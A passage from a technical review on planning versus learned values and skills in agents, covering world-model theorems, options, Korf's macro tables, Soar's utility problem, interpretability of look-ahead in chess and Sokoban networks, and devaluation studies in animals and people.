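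They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true if "model-free" means having no knowledge of the environment's dynamics, but the term usually describes an agent that learns and acts without an explicit predictor. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" is also loosely defined, with uses ranging from learned simulators to models that generate observations and actions together. Forward-backward representations are hard to classify as model-free or model-based because they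 estimate how often the agent will visit each state in the future without separately predicting the next state.

The theorem also does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that the policy encodes a model, which is different from using one. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions, and the observer could recover the probabilities from it, but looking up an action would involve no prediction or comparison. Learned values can therefore replace search at the moment of decision even for a very general agent, but the agent must still learn the information a search would need.

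Few real agents meet the conditions. Meta Motivo, for example, takes rewards that depend on its current state, so a single reward cannot specify doing one thing and then another unless the state records what the agent has already done. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that no useful limit on an imperfect agent's failure rate can hold for all goals. It replaces the guarantee with a local one, in which success on a particular set of goals shows that the agent models one transition accurately. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, though an observer recovers a less accurate model from agents that act partly at random.

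Even a perfect model of this kind may not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose two lamps always light up together. An agent can achieve every goal involving them without knowing which one switches on the other. But if someone cuts the wire between them and controls the first lamp by hand, the agent needs to know which lamp used to switch on the other. Richens and colleagues use a similar argument to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

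## Theory and experiments on learned skills

A learned skill lets an agent make one choice where it would otherwise have to make many. In a task of 60 steps with four actions available at each, a search that tried every plan would compare 4⁶⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁶. An agent with eight skills that each last ten steps has to choose only six times, so there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible plans. With 16 skills there are about 16.8 million, and a computer can still check them all.

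Skills alone shorten the search, but the agent must still compare 262,144 plans unless it also has a value for each skill in each state, or a policy that picks skills directly. With values, it compares eight numbers at each of six decisions, 48 in all. Values for the four single actions would also remove the search, but the agent would then compare 240 numbers.

Skills also make values easier to use. A ten-step skill in the wrong direction delays the reward by 20 steps, while a single wrong step delays it by two. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this makes the action gap about nine times wider, so the agent can tolerate larger value errors. But the agent also gives up nearly all of its possible plans. If each skill always produces the same actions from a given state, eight skills can produce at most 262,144 of the 10³⁶ sequences, and the best sequence may not be among them.

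### Options and their Bellman equation

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. $I$ is the set of states where the agent may start the option, $\pi$ is the policy it then follows, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. For an option that opens a door, $I$ contains the states with a door, $\pi$ reaches for the knob and turns it, and $\beta$ is 1 once the door is open. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the theory also covers agents that mix actions with skills.

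The best values that an agent can achieve with a set of options $O$ satisfy

$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o \in O_s} \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} R_k + \gamma^k V^*_O(s')\bigr]$$

where $O_s$ contains the options that can start in $s$, $k$ is the number of steps the option takes, and $s'$ is the state where it stops. Both $k$ and $s'$ can be random. The proof for greedy actions carries over: an agent that always takes the option with the highest exact value earns $V^*_O$. This equals $V^*$ if $O$ includes all the single actions, but otherwise it can be lower.

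In the six-cell corridor from the section on proofs, suppose the agent also has an option that walks right until it reaches cell 6. Value iteration then needs two sweeps instead of six. The first sweep gives cell 6 its value of 1. The second uses the option to update all the other cells at once, discounting that value by their distance from cell 6. Cell 1 is five steps away, so it gets 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

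Sutton and colleagues use the example of a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where actions sometimes move the agent in the wrong direction. Each of eight options takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of the room's two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, value iteration over these options found the best policy for every cell in two sweeps. After two sweeps with single actions, correct values had spread only two cells from the goal. Each sweep over options also took less computation, because each cell had two options to evaluate instead of four actions.

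When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, because they all end in hallways. Adding the single actions made the goal reachable. The values spread one cell per sweep until they reached a hallway, then a whole room at a time, and were close to correct everywhere after four sweeps.

The hallway options shortened the planning, and once planning had finished, the agent could choose options by value without search. But Sutton and colleagues built the options by hand and gave the agent accurate models of where each one ends, and the count of sweeps doesn't include that work. They also cite a study in which extra options slowed value iteration because the starting values were too high.

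### Solving Rubik's Cube by lookup

Stored skills can remove search completely, as Korf (1985) showed with Rubik's Cube in *Macro-Operators*. The cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ states, and Korf could find no simple estimate of how far a state is from the solution. Korf tested four plausible estimates, such as the number of pieces in place, on a smaller 2×2×2 cube, where a computer could calculate every true distance. None correlated positively with the true distance. Hadar and colleagues later trained networks that learned useful estimates for the full cube, but used those estimates to guide a search.

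Korf's program uses macros instead. A macro is a fixed sequence of moves that the program treats as one, which makes it a simple kind of option. The program has a table of 238 macros, with a column for each piece and a row for each position and orientation that the piece might have. It solves the cube like this:

1. It finds the first piece and looks up the macro for that piece's present position and orientation.
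2. It carries out the macro, which brings the piece home.
3. It finds the next piece and looks up its macro. This macro may move the finished piece along the way, but puts it back by the end.
4. It continues in the same way until every piece is home.

The cube has 20 movable pieces, so this takes at most 20 lookups, and the program never compares one move with another.

The method works because the cube has a property that Korf calls operator decomposability, which means that where a turn sends a piece depends only on that piece's position and orientation. A macro that puts the fifth piece in its solved position and orientation and restores the first four therefore works however the other 15 are arranged. Without this property, the table might need a separate macro for every state of the cube.

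The Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3×3 frame, has serial decomposability, a weaker version of the property. A tile can move only if it is next to the empty square, so the program must first bring the empty square to its goal position and then place the tiles one at a time.

Decomposability also keeps the table small. In the Eight Puzzle, the empty square has nine possible positions, the first tile then has eight, and so on down to three, after which the last two tiles have only one possible arrangement. The puzzle has 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 states, but the table has only 42 entries, the sum of those seven numbers. Seven of the entries are for pieces already in place, so the program needs only 35 macros.

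Building the table does take search. Korf's learning program started from the solved cube and tried sequences of moves. If a sequence left the first four pieces in place and moved the fifth, reversing it gave a macro that returned the fifth piece to its solved position. A single search therefore filled all but seven entries, and the program made the rest by joining macros it had already found. The whole process took under 15 minutes on a computer of the time.

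Korf shows that, given enough memory, learning the table takes about as long as solving one puzzle by search with the same subgoals. After a few puzzles, the table should therefore have saved as much time as it took to learn, far sooner than the ChessBench network would.

Lookup makes the solutions longer. On the 2×2×2 cube they average 27 moves, while the shortest possible solutions average 8.76. On the full cube they average 86, still fewer than the 125 Korf found in an informal survey of ten human solvers.

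Korf's table is the clearest case of skills removing the need to search when the agent acts, but few tasks decompose so neatly. A robot pushing one cube may knock over another, so what happens to each cube depends on where the others are. It can also be hard to tell whether a problem decomposes this way. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* proves that this question is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

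### The utility problem

Many other programs of the period kept searching and used stored macros or rules to speed the search up. This could also slow it down. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, point out that every macro adds a branch to the search. If an agent adds eight skills to its four actions, it has 12 choices per decision, and a search over $m$ decisions covers $12^m$ sequences. In the 60-step task, this is fewer than $4^{60}$ only if $m$ is 33 or less, so the skills must cut the number of decisions almost in half to make the search smaller.

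Finding the right rule also takes time, because the program has to check whether each one applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state that the rules must save more time in total than the program spends checking them. Otherwise the program is slower after learning than before, which researchers call the utility problem. One remedy is to store less. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, describes a program that saved part of a plan only if that part came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem.

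*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) measured the problem in Soar, a system intended to have general intelligence. When Soar solves a subproblem by search, it stores the result as a rule, or chunk, that gives the answer directly the next time. The table shows how learning affected eight tasks. A speed below 1 means Soar became slower.

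| Task | Reduction in steps | Increase in time per step | Speed relative to before learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 |
| Water jugs | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 |
| Eight Puzzle | 6.5 times | 6.6 times | 0.99 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 16 times | 0.85 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | 16 times | 0.32 |
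| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |

Every task took far fewer steps after learning, but four took as much time as before or more. Soar had learned only 3 to 14 chunks in each of those four, so having too many chunks was not the cause. A chunk saves Soar a search among actions, but its conditions contain variables, and Soar may have to search through many ways of filling them in to check whether the chunk applies. Suppose a chunk applies when a route of five links joins two points on a map. If each point has four neighbours, checking the chunk can mean following 4⁵ = 1,024 routes.

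Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting what a chunk's conditions can express, so that checking them never takes a combinatorial search. They found chunks this slow to check in only these four of several dozen tasks.

Having many chunks turned out to be less of a problem when each was easy to match. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) tested a Soar program that finds ways to send messages to the right people in an organization. It started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more over 200 problems. The effort of matching rules at each decision did not grow, and Doorenbos and colleagues could not explain why. Total time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and rose by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks, but later problems took far fewer decisions.

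Chunks replaced some of this program's searches. The program stopped using one component, pathfinder, during problem 164, because chunks now covered every situation in which pathfinder would have run. But the program as a whole kept learning roughly one new chunk for every six decisions. Soar creates chunks only after working through a subproblem, so the program was still searching even after it had learned 10,000 chunks.

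A neural network mostly avoids the computation that matching requires, since one pass takes the same amount however many situations the network has learned to handle. But if the agent uses the network's skills in a search, each additional skill still adds a branch.

### Choosing which skills to learn

An agent that may store any skill can store the whole solution to a task as one option and never plan again. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* that this makes the search for the best skill uninteresting unless something limits the choice. Their main results concern options that start in one particular state and end in another. They prove that it is NP-hard to find the fewest such options that let value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps, even when every action has a predictable result.

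The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest groups that together include every item on a list. Each item becomes a state three steps from the goal, and the first step leads to a state representing one of the groups that contain the item. Adding a shortcut from a group's state to the goal puts every item in that group within two steps of the goal. The fewest shortcuts that let value iteration finish in two sweeps therefore correspond to the fewest groups that cover the list.

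Jinnai and colleagues give an algorithm that comes reasonably close to the smallest set of options in tasks with predictable results, but running it takes more computation than solving the task. They recommend using it to judge faster methods. In a grid of four rooms, the best options started near the doorways. A simple method for finding such bottlenecks did almost as well, especially when only a few options were allowed.

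The theorem therefore rules out a fast method that always finds the best skills (unless P = NP), but an agent may still find useful ones. Planning time in the theorem is measured in sweeps of value iteration, so the result concerns how far skills shorten planning before the agent acts. If finding the skills takes more computation than solving one task, they save computation only when the agent can reuse them.

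In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) asked why agents that learn with skills often do better than agents that don't. They tested the supposed benefits separately on tasks that involved walking, navigating and handling objects. Most of the advantage came from better exploration. Easier policy learning and the hierarchical structure itself contributed much less, and simpler exploration methods inspired by hierarchy performed about as well as the hierarchical agents.

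The 60-step task from the opening suggests why. Suppose only one plan earns a reward, and the skills can produce it. An agent that picks single actions at random finds that plan once in about 10³⁶ attempts, while one that picks skills at random finds it once in 262,144. This benefit comes while the agent is collecting experience, so it does not show that the agent must still choose among skills after training.

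However, exploration cannot explain every gain. A hierarchical policy also helped Park and colleagues' robots on the eight-cube task, even though the robots learned from fixed recordings without exploring.

More recent work looks for skills inside sequence models, such as language models, which generate their output in small pieces called tokens, one at a time. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning normally explores by varying individual tokens. If the reward depends on a long sequence, such small variations may never earn it. The paper instead proposes internal RL, which generates actions within the model's internal representations and reinforces controllers there. This method learned from sparse rewards where standard reinforcement learning failed. As in Nachum and colleagues' experiments,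 the benefit appears during training. The result does not show whether such a model would still gain from comparing several plans before it acts.

The experiments in the previous section's giant mazes more directly compare reacting with learned skills to planning over them. Graph search greatly improved HIQL, which reacts by picking each subgoal with a learned policy. With the humanoid, graph search added much less to OTA, whose values for longer stretches of movement already worked well without search.

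### Where chains of skills break

A chain of skills breaks if one skill ends where the next cannot start. In Sutton and colleagues' definition of a sequence of two options, the agent skips the second option if the first ends outside the second's start set. Their hallway options avoid this problem because each hallway is in the start set of options for the next room. Korf's macros also avoid it because each one ends with the next piece ready to be placed.

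Learned skills offer no such guarantee. If each skill has a 95% chance of ending where the next can start, a chain of six skills completes all five handovers 77% of the time, and a chain of 20 completes all 19 only 38% of the time. Values can reduce these failures if the agent learned them from the states where its skills actually end. For example, it might prefer a slow way of picking up a cup because that leaves the cup upright for pouring. But if no skill leads into the next one's start set, neither values nor a search over the same skills can help. The agent then needs single actions or a new skill to reach that set.

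The best route may also skip the states where one skill ends and the next begins. Korf's solutions for the 2×2×2 cube are three times longer than necessary because they must pass through states with the first few pieces in place, which the shortest solution need not do. Solution length also depends on the choice of subgoals. In the Eight Puzzle, Korf's usual order for placing the tiles gives an average solution of 39.8 moves, while an order chosen to be inefficient gives 58.1.

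Sutton and colleagues recover some of this loss by letting the agent interrupt an option. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again has the higher value. They prove that this cannot make the agent worse off when the values are correct. For example, an agent walking to a landmark could turn towards its next destination before reaching the landmark. Interruption needs no search, but it would not help Korf's program much. Halfway through a macro, the finished pieces are out of place, so switching could mean starting again from the first piece.

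A new task may require familiar skills in an unfamiliar order. Suppose a robot has always filled a cup at the sink and then carried it to the table. If the water is now at the table, the robot must carry the empty cup there first, but its old values for that choice may be low. The skills still work, and the robot can plan a new order if it has a model of what each one does. Sutton and colleagues planned this way after moving the goal to the middle of a room. They kept the same hallway options and models, added single-step actions, and computed new values. An agent that must use six different skills once each has only 720 orders to compare, but it must still compare them or learn new values.

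Korf's table can handle a new goal without further search. The program works out one macro solution from the present state to the table's original goal and another from the new goal to the original one. It then carries out the first solution, followed by the second in reverse. The combined solution is about twice as long as a solution to the original goal, and the method works only because every move on the cube can be undone.

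## Looking inside networks that were given no search

Anyone can read Korf's table of macros and see that it contains only lists of moves, with no search. Neural networks are much harder to read. A chess network that plays without tree search may still work out future moves inside its layers, in which case training would have moved the search into the network rather than replaced it.

Claims that a network "plans" or "searches" can mean different things. In learned look-ahead, the network represents one of its own likely later moves and uses it to choose the present one, which requires only a single line of play. To compare continuations, the network must follow at least two lines and favour the move that leads to the better one. A general search, such as tree search, can compare many lines and goes deeper when it has more time. Evidence that a network looks ahead therefore does not show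 that it compares lines, and a network that compares two lines may still be unable to use extra time.

### Future moves in Leela's policy network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined one of Leela's policy networks with the tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers, and at each layer it holds a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information between squares.

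In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count both sides' moves, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network uses information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

Their first method, activation patching, works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and save its activations.
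2. Run it on an altered copy of the position, for example with one piece moved.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls. A large fall means that the square held information the network needed.

The researchers chose alterations that changed Leela's answer but hardly affected a smaller, weaker Leela network, so that the difference would be mostly undetectable by simple rules of thumb. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination had an average effect equivalent to reducing a probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a reduction from 50% to only 37%.

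The second method is ablation, which means switching off part of the network. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Switching off the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

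Other heads link squares that a particular piece can move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, Jenner and colleagues took the piece that makes the third move and blocked its heads from carrying information out of the square where it lands. In 60% of these puzzles, the correct move lost at least as much probability as in the cases just described, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what the piece could do from that square.

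The third method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the activations. Given the first move, the probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, its accuracy was only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. Probing shows only that the information is present, so the evidence that the network uses it comes from patching and ablation.

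Together these results are good evidence of look-ahead along one line. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

### How the choice of puzzles limits the result

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that the weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500, or 2.5%. This is a sensible way to test for look-ahead, because a researcher can only search the activations for a future move if the line is already known. But it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, where several moves may be about equally good.

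The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

In a puzzle with one solution, the first and third moves are also linked. A network that had learned to recognize the whole combination of knight sacrifice and rook mate as a single pattern would still need information from h4, and a probe could still predict the rook move. The heads that follow each piece's movement work in many different positions, which makes a large collection of memorized combinations less likely but does not rule out something between memorization and looking ahead.

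### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting both sides' moves. Patching the fifth move's destination had some effect in most types of five-move puzzle. For the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, the probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network. Seven moves is therefore close to the longest look-ahead anyone has detected, and Leela does not reliably look that far ahead.

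The results also depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The fifth move's destination mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It hardly mattered when the player was recapturing. The head in layer 12 carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third, which Cruz takes as a sign that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. Cruz concedes that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

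To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about a half. Patching the third move's destination in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Weighing the two lines against each other would produce this effect, but so would the requirement that move probabilities add up to 1, since anything that weakens one move strengthens the rest. The experiment shows that future moves from two different lines can affect the choice, but the comparison may only be the final step that turns the scores of moves into probabilities.

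Lin and colleagues found further signs that Leela processes candidate moves side by side. They approximated each layer of the newer BT4 network with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at once. They traced which features influenced each candidate move. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average. The overlap was 1.6% when the network clearly preferred one move and 8.4% when it was undecided. When the preference was clear, switching off a feature changed later features in the same move's pathway by 67% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

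The network's design encourages separate pathways for different moves, because it scores each move using only the final activations on the squares where the move starts and ends. Separate pathways also do not show that the network considers the moves that would follow each option, since a network that judged every move by its immediate features would have them too.

In the mate in one that BT4 missed, for example, Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. When they copied it onto the mating square, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell from 29% to 9%. Switching off a feature that detects the seemingly irrelevant pawn raised the probability to 91%. These features describe which pieces attack and defend in the present position, so they help evaluate a candidate move without looking further ahead. Another of their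 examples does show the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

### Solutions that later layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela's policy network can represent the winning line and still choose another move. A program that finds a forced mate by tree search will normally play it. They read a choice of move from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, by switching off everything that later layers add and passing the activations straight to the output. In many puzzles, the move read from a middle layer was correct but the full network's move was not. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

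They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board. The network could therefore finish these combinations once the first move, which it did not choose itself, had been played.

The signs of look-ahead were still there. The third move's destination was again unusually important. In 62% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single connection in layer 12 had more effect than cutting all the head's other connections. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The effects of patching and ablation were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability and so had less to lose.

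About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution. In 63%, the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer's last processing step. To see what kinds of moves the later layers ranked higher, Sandmann and colleagues scored each possible move for king safety and threats, using formulas from an old version of Stockfish. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

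They then tested whether this preference caused the forgetting. From ordinary positions, they calculated a change in the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The network's solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best setting, it newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

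This is strong evidence that a preference for safe play affects the final choice, but weaker evidence that look-ahead had found all the recovered solutions. With the same change, the network solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so pushing the network towards aggressive play should help whether or not it has already found the answer. A more direct test used forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the next-to-last layer ranked the correct move first. When the connection in layer 12 was cut, the correct move lost first place in 30% of them. Look-ahead through this connection was decisive in those puzzles, and other connections or simpler rules may account for the rest.

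Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the tree search that produces Leela's training data. The search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the training target did not cause the forgetting. They suggest that caution works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

In 97% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value estimates were also higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. One step of lookahead with those values would therefore have corrected most of these mistakes, which is consistent with Leela's higher puzzle score when it chooses moves by value. Internal look-ahead is only one influence on the policy network's choice, so it does not fully replace the tree search in the full engine.

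### Plans in Sokoban agents

Leela learned from the results of tree search, so its look-ahead may partly copy what that search found. Sokoban agents show that plans can also develop without search in training. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to push four boxes onto four targets, using rewards alone. The agent cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Its network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

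The agent solved 99% of the test levels. Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute. It solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels. Guez and colleagues judge whether an agent plans by its behavior, namely whether it copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time. The agent fits this definition, but the test does not show what the network does while it waits.

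*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* probes a similar agent's network to predict, for each square, whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaces any route that proves to be blocked. When the agent has to wait for five steps, the predictions become steadily more accurate.

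The researchers also changed the agent's plans by altering its activations. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they marked the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels when the change concerned its own path, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time on average. The network therefore does more than represent one future move, because it revises a whole plan and its actions depend on the revision.

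Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also found that early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments, and making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to delay moves it could not undo until its plan was better.

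They found no sign that the network held several plans at once or gave each plan a value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by generating complete plans and picking the best.

A later study of the network's weights changes part of that picture. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that particular activations on each square stand for pushing a box in a particular direction. The network builds a route as follows:

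- It marks possible first pushes next to boxes and possible last pushes next to targets.
- Fixed connections between neighbouring squares extend each route, preferring to continue in a straight line.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. This works as a form of backtracking.
- Where two routes disagree about which way to push a box, the more strongly activated direction suppresses the other.

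In a level with two equally good routes, both were active in the network at first, and then one suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a network compares continuations internally.

The network compares routes differently from a tree search, because its activations do not measure how much reward a route will bring. The agent usually prefers shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner and can then suppress the others. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They liken the activations to learned action values. They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, which is a further claim about its objective.

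### Whether more time allows a deeper search

Leela's policy network cannot search deeper when it has more time, because it makes a single pass through 15 layers for every position. The Sokoban network can keep running, so it could in principle carry out a general search.

The evidence so far suggests that these networks learn a limited form of search. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six steps of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly after more than 16. Levels that needed more waiting tended to have longer solutions, but the waiting time needed did not correlate with the number of states an A* search had to examine.

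They also adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor on boards up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, even with extra time. A general search would solve these levels easily because they are long but straightforward. In the later study, the network solved a 40×40 level after the connections that extend routes were strengthened by a factor of 1.4. The limit therefore seems to be how well the network can maintain a long route.

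Explicit search also remained stronger on difficult levels. A larger version of Guez and colleagues' agent solved 80% of their hardest set in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

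## Studies of people and animals

Researchers mostly infer planning from behaviour, because they cannot read a plan from a living brain as directly as from a Sokoban network. They train an animal or a person on a task, change something about the task, and watch the next choice. A subject that plans can allow for the change at once, while one that relies on stored values is still using values learned before the change.

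### Rats and food they no longer want

In the classic test, called outcome devaluation, a rat learns to press a lever for food. While the rat has no access to the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat cannot discover during the test that the food has become less rewarding. If it presses less than usual, it has combined its knowledge of what the lever brings with its knowledge of what that food is now worth, and psychologists call the behaviour goal-directed. If it presses as before, it is using something it stored while the food was still good, and they call the behaviour a habit.

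Rats normally respond to devaluation after a little training but not after a lot, according to *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003). Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex ignored devaluation even after little training. Rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area stayed goal-directed, still responding to devaluation after long training. Goal-directed and habitual control therefore depend on different parts of the brain.

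The effect of training is not this simple in every experiment. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained rats to press a lever for food for 2, 8 or 16 days, with 10 or 11 rats in each group. Before the test, the rats spent an hour eating either ordinary chow or the food they had worked for. Only the 8-day group pressed less after filling up on the food from training. The 16-day group fits the usual account of habits, but two days is very little time to form a habit. The 2-day group may not yet have learned which food the lever brought.

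Some actions never become habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes this result in many devaluation studies, including a classic one in which rats performed two actions for two different foods.

The evidence in people is weaker still. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long training made people keep working for a devalued snack, but *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) lists several failed replications and adds another, which used money instead of food. It suggests that many apparent habits come from faulty devaluation, since a person who still wants the snack has a good reason to keep working for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits, and *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) found none with a different test,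 which checks whether people stop acting once the action no longer makes the reward more likely. But *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found an effect of long training in more than one version of its task. Laboratory training may be too short, or people may override their habits when they know they are being tested.

### Changing rewards and changing routes

Devaluation changes only the reward, so it cannot distinguish planning from a strategy between planning and stored values. An agent that relies on successor features, which are stored predictions of where its choices lead, would pass the test without planning.

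Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, designed a test that can tell them apart. In its simplest form, room A leads to B and then to C, while room D leads to E and then to F. C holds a large reward and F a small one, so people learn to prefer starting in A. They then practise from B and E only, and either C and F swap rewards or the routes cross, so that B leads to F and E leads to C. In both cases D is now the better start, and people have seen everything they need to work this out. But a stored prediction that A leads to C stays correct if the rewards swap and becomes wrong if the routes cross.

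Participants switched to the better start more successfully when the rewards had changed. A second experiment added policy revaluation, in which a new reward appears in a place that participants had rarely visited because it held nothing. To collect it, they must make a different choice along the way. Stored predictions should fail here too, because they reflect almost no visits to that place, and participants did perform worse than after an ordinary reward change.

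Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a larger, preregistered version with 520 people. The main comparison used 130 light drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash. They spent 24 rounds learning which of four routes paid best, then nine rounds starting partway along the routes, where they saw the change. They then completed five test rounds from the original start, without feedback.

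| | Reward changes | Transition changes | New reward in a rarely visited place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | no switch | no switch | no switch |
| Stored predictions under the old policy | switch | no switch | no switch |
| Planning with a correct model | switch | switch | switch |
| People in Musial and colleagues' test | often switched | rarely switched | often switched |

The odds of switching were about 1,190 times higher after a reward change than after a transition change. Ratios this large are hard to interpret. A clearer result is that people switched no more often after a transition change than in a control condition where the best route stayed the same.

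The last column contradicts the 2017 account. Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People may plan, but learn about rewards faster than about transitions. Or they may store predictions of where they would go if they chose at random, which would give some weight to every place, including those they usually avoid. The second explanation fitted the choices somewhat better, especially when the model also made some use of ordinary stored values. People also answered faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds) than after reward changes (576), although a planner would have had to work out a new route after a transition change.

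Musial and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule out either explanation. This weakens the case for stored predictions, because the failure on rarely visited places was the main evidence against slow learning of transitions. The difficulty with changed routes is well supported and shows that people do not always recompute a plan from everything they have just seen.

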